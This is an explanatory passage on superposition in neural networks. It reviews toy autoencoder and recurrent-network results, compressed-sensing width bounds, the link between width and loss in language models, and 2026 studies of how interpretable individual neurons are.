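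*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that overlapping features can help a network that raises its output to an odd power q, such as a cube, when inputs are very sparse. The proof assumes inputs symmetric around zero, equally important features and no bias, and it measures the reduction in loss relative to always outputting zero. A linear network, or a nonlinear one whose features do not overlap, can achieve a reduction of order pm. With overlapping features and very sparse inputs, the nonlinear network can achieve a reduction of order pm^q. For a cube and ten dimensions, this requires p below roughly 0.001 and increases the reduction by a factor of order 100, though the proof leaves the constants unspecified.

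A cubic activation reduces interference differently from a ReLU. Cubing an interference of 0.3 gives 0.027, while a signal of 1 stays at 1, so the function suppresses small interference of either sign. It doesn't reduce interference between an antipodal pair of features, which is as large as the signal. Both functions can reduce interference more than they reduce the signal, which a linear function can't do.

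### Recurrent networks with and without a ReLU

In *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) tested the same two conditions in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden vector forward. The network receives one number per step and must output it after a fixed delay. With linear recurrence, the hidden vector is a sum of all past inputs, each multiplied by a direction that depends on its age. Inputs of different ages therefore act as separate features, and a long enough delay requires more features than the hidden vector has dimensions.

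At each step, the output should depend only on the direction of the input whose turn it is. In a fully linear network with two hidden dimensions, the directions formed a spiral that shrank toward zero, so old inputs gradually faded. Adding a ReLU to the output makes half of the plane free of interference, because any direction with a negative overlap with the readout produces no output on its own. This half can hold many directions at once, since the network does not have to read them out until later. Packing is harder in the original toy model because every feature needs its own output at the same time.

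Networks with the ReLU used this region only when the inputs were sparse. On dense inputs they learned a spiral similar to the linear network's, and the directions from the newest input to the one due for output spanned about 90°. As sparsity increased, the angle jumped to about 270°, and the largest of the unwanted directions moved into the free half. Sharma and colleagues suggest that dense inputs prevent this because several inputs are active at once. The negative contributions would cancel the real signal before it reached the ReLU, as two active features do in an antipodal pair.

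Linear recurrence forces the directions to follow a spiral, so these networks could not move all the unwanted directions into the free half. Networks that also had a ReLU in the recurrence could do so, and they forgot old inputs abruptly instead of gradually. Sharma and colleagues gave such a network five input features of unequal importance. With no delay, it reproduced the pentagon. With a delay of one step it kept three features, and with long delays it kept only the most important one, because each stored feature needed a separate direction for every step of the delay.

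## How many features fit in large networks, and what this says about language models

When a network has thousands of features, the interference in each output is the sum of many small contributions and behaves like random noise. This makes large networks easier to analyze than small ones, because only the strength of the noise matters, not the exact arrangement of the directions. If E = np is the average number of active features, storing all n features becomes worthwhile for a ReLU output model once m exceeds roughly E log(n/E), which is far below n when inputs are sparse.

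### Interference as noise

Cowsik and colleagues gave the first full account of this limit. They trained the ReLU output model on up to 8,192 equally important features, with separate weights for the encoder and the decoder. In large networks, every feature reached its own output with nearly the same weight a, and every output had nearly the same negative bias b. In one network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the weights were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases −0.18 ± 0.01. Each output is therefore approximately

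y_i = ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b)

where ν_i is the interference. It approaches a Gaussian distribution as n grows, because no small group of features dominates the sum. The bias can absorb its mean, so only its variance affects the loss.

This variance has a lower limit, which comes from the rank of the map from input to output. Suppose we scale the map so that each feature has a weight of 1 on its own output. The n diagonal entries then add up to n, and so do the eigenvalues, of which at most m are nonzero. The squares of m numbers that add up to n must total at least n²/m, so the squared entries in an average row total at least n/m. The feature's own weight accounts for 1 of this, and the rest is interference:

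Var(ν_i) ≥ v(n/m − 1)

where v = p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of one feature, as before.

Cowsik and colleagues then built weights by hand that reach this limit, using a regular pattern of positive and negative entries that looks like a Persian rug. After they tuned a and b, the loss was essentially the same as that of the trained networks. Training had therefore found the best solution of this symmetric kind, even though the individual trained weights looked random.

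The linear model's loss falls only in proportion to m/n, but the ReLU model's loss drops sharply while m/n is still small. The ReLU loss starts at about p/3 per feature, the loss from ignoring the feature, and falls to the order of p²n/m once m/n is well above p. Cowsik and colleagues show that any decoder that applies a function to each output separately, or filters out some of the outputs, leaves an error of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. Such a decoder receives only the sum x_i + ν_i and can't determine how much of it is noise. Most of the remaining error is in the values of the active features, not in identifying which features are active.

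### From some features to all of them

The symmetric solution gives every feature a direction, but *Emergent phases of superposition* shows that narrow networks don't, even when all features are equally important and equally frequent. The main experiment has 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average. At small widths, the features split into a group with directions of substantial length and a group with almost none. As the width m increased, the second group shrank continuously until it disappeared. The networks represented more than m features throughout, so they used superposition both before and after the second group disappeared.

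The critical width follows from comparing the cost of storing a feature with the cost of dropping it. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, as in this experiment, dropping a feature costs about (4/3)E/n at any width. If the network stores all the features, each one costs about

(2/3) · E²/(mn) · log(n/E)

These costs are equal at m = ½ E log(n/E). The predicted transition is at twice this width, because each additional feature also adds noise to the outputs of all the others:

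m* ≈ E log(n/E)

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this is about 265 dimensions. The trained networks followed the predicted dependence on E. The constant factor is less reliable, because the formula wrongly predicts how it changes with the spread of the values.

When m is far below m*, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and it grows in proportion to E and hardly changes with m. When m is far above m*, the loss falls as 1/m and grows roughly as E². With 500 dimensions and 10,000 features, ten of them active on average, the formula predicts that about 7% of the variance is unexplained, compared with 95% for the linear model. The sharp drop that Cowsik and colleagues observed is part of the same transition, since m*/n equals p log(1/p).

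Some real features occur more often than others. When the frequencies followed a mild power law, the network had to be wider to represent all the features, because it stored the rarest ones last. Its loss was still lower, since frequent features received more of the space and less noise.

### Compressed sensing and the choice of decoder

The formula for m* also appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Here the measurements are the m entries of h = Wx. A classical result is that, for a suitable W, on the order of k log(n/k) measurements are enough to exactly recover every input with at most k active features. The logarithm comes from the number of possible sets of k active features, which the measurements must distinguish.

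The decoders are very different, however. The classical decoder uses W to search, separately for each input, for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed h. The toy model multiplies by one matrix and applies a threshold, which always leaves some error. But the width grows with the number of active features in the same way for both.

A linear decoder needs more dimensions if it has to work on every input. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) require a fixed linear map to keep the error on every feature below ε for every input with at most k active features. A width of order k² log n is sufficient. Their construction uses random directions in enough dimensions to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that even k overlaps of the same sign add up to less than ε. They also prove a lower bound of order (k²/log k)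 log(n/k), so no linear decoder can do much better. If the width is too small, some feature must have substantial interference of the same sign from k others, and an input that activates those k features pushes the error above ε.

Such inputs may be rare. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* fixes the set of active features in advance and draws the directions at random. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows as √k instead of k. The error on every feature stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

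m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For a million features with ten active, this formula requires about 1,500 dimensions to keep the error within 0.5 with a 1% chance of failure. That error is small enough to tell a feature with value 1 from an inactive one. By the same kind of estimate, random directions would need about 26,000 dimensions to work for every set of ten. The 1,500-dimension guarantee applies to one set at a time, so a given W may still fail on some other sets.

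These results are consistent with the linear model's failure to store more than m independent features because the two cases measure error differently. In the example with 1,500 dimensions, each output has a typical error of about 0.08, well within the tolerance. The toy model's loss adds up the squared errors on all million outputs, for a total of about 6,500, while outputting zero everywhere would give a loss of only 10. The linear model minimizes its loss by shrinking its outputs almost to zero, which explains about 0.15% of the variance.

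A ReLU with a negative bias greatly reduces this total. With a threshold at 0.4, about five standard deviations of the interference, fewer than one of the million inactive outputs would be positive on average. Larger weights can restore the active features to their correct size, and the total squared error falls to about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a bias and a nonlinear activation barely increase the number of features a probe can read. Their criterion already allows small errors on inactive features, and the ReLU mainly removes those errors. It can't correct an output when the interference is as large as the signal.

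| What the decoder must achieve | Decoder | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery of every k-sparse input | Search for a sparse solution | k log(n/k) |
| Error below ε on each feature, for every k-sparse input | Fixed linear map | About k² log n |
| The same, with high probability for a given active set | Linear map, random directions | k log n |
| Low total squared error, E features active on average | ReLU with bias | E log(n/E) |
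| Low total squared error, independent features | Linear map | Close to n |

The choice of decoder also matters for interpreting language models. Researchers often look for features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a hidden vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Standard versions read all their features in one step, much like the toy model. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* argues that a language model could pack features more densely than these tools can read, because transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can do iterative decoding.

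### Width and loss in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used the toy model to predict how a language model's loss should depend on its width if it stores features in overlapping directions, then tested the prediction on real language models. In the toy model, features had unequal frequencies, and weight decay controlled superposition. Strong weight decay shrank the directions of rare features to zero, so the network stored only the frequent ones. Negative weight decay, which pulled every direction toward length one, made the network store nearly all the features.

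With weak superposition, the loss was approximately proportional to the total frequency of the features the network had dropped. It followed a power law in m only if the frequencies did. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for frequencies that declined exponentially, linearly or as a power law. This is because squared overlaps determine the loss, and when many directions of length one share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least about 1/m. The loss fell faster than 1/m when the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5.

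Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. A token's direction is its row in the matrix that turns the final hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. The models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. After the researchers subtracted a constant for each combination of dataset and model family, the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a power of −0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind used to study how loss depends on model size.

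The exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, which supports a link between overlap and loss. But the tests don't isolate width as the cause, because the wider models were usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth probably contributes a similar share of the loss. The overlaps also don't show that training arranged the tokens in a special way. Random directions have the same average squared overlap of 1/m, and some overlap is unavoidable when 50,000 nonzero vectors share a few thousand dimensions. Finally, the tests cover only the tokens a model can output, which may not behave like the more abstract features inside it.

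There is also some evidence for the transition at m*. *Emergent phases of superposition* cites work by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. When the width was below a critical value proportional to E log(n/E), the loss stopped improving at a floor, which they attributed to dropped features.

### Clean neurons and overlapping directions

Evidence from 2026 suggests that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than early work on superposition assumed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates depend on what counts as one job and on the threshold below which activations are ignored. Cammarata attributes most of the cases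 where neurons appear to mix jobs to neurons that expand to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Looking at what a neuron contributes, as well as what activates it, gives a similar picture. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password cracker and to questions about the Gospels, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

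Neurons also appear to be sparse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 models under the same limit on the loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

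All of this evidence is about neurons, and we can infer little from it about whether directions overlap elsewhere in the model. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a hidden vector that each layer reads and adds to. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes what a neuron adds to this stream as its activation times one fixed vector. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 such neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so their vectors could not all be perpendicular even if every neuron had exactly one function.

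This overlap alone does not establish superposition, because many neurons may write the same feature, and some probably do. The largest Gemma 3 model uses about 286,000 neurons per token, but its stream has only 5,376 dimensions, and no decoder could recover that many independent values from so few dimensions. Either the neurons often contribute to shared features, or later layers don't depend on their separate values. In both cases, we can't estimate E by counting active neurons.

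The neuron findings weaken the original argument from polysemantic neurons, but they are compatible with overlapping features in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this overlap in the stream, where the need for it is greater, but not among the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

Computing with features also differs from storing them. The toy models in this section only have to return their inputs, whereas a network that computes must produce new values accurate enough for later steps to use. Cowsik and colleagues note that noise from early steps tends to compound. Elhage and colleagues trained a related toy network to output absolute values and concluded that it computed on features in superposition, but researchers dispute whether trained toy models do this.
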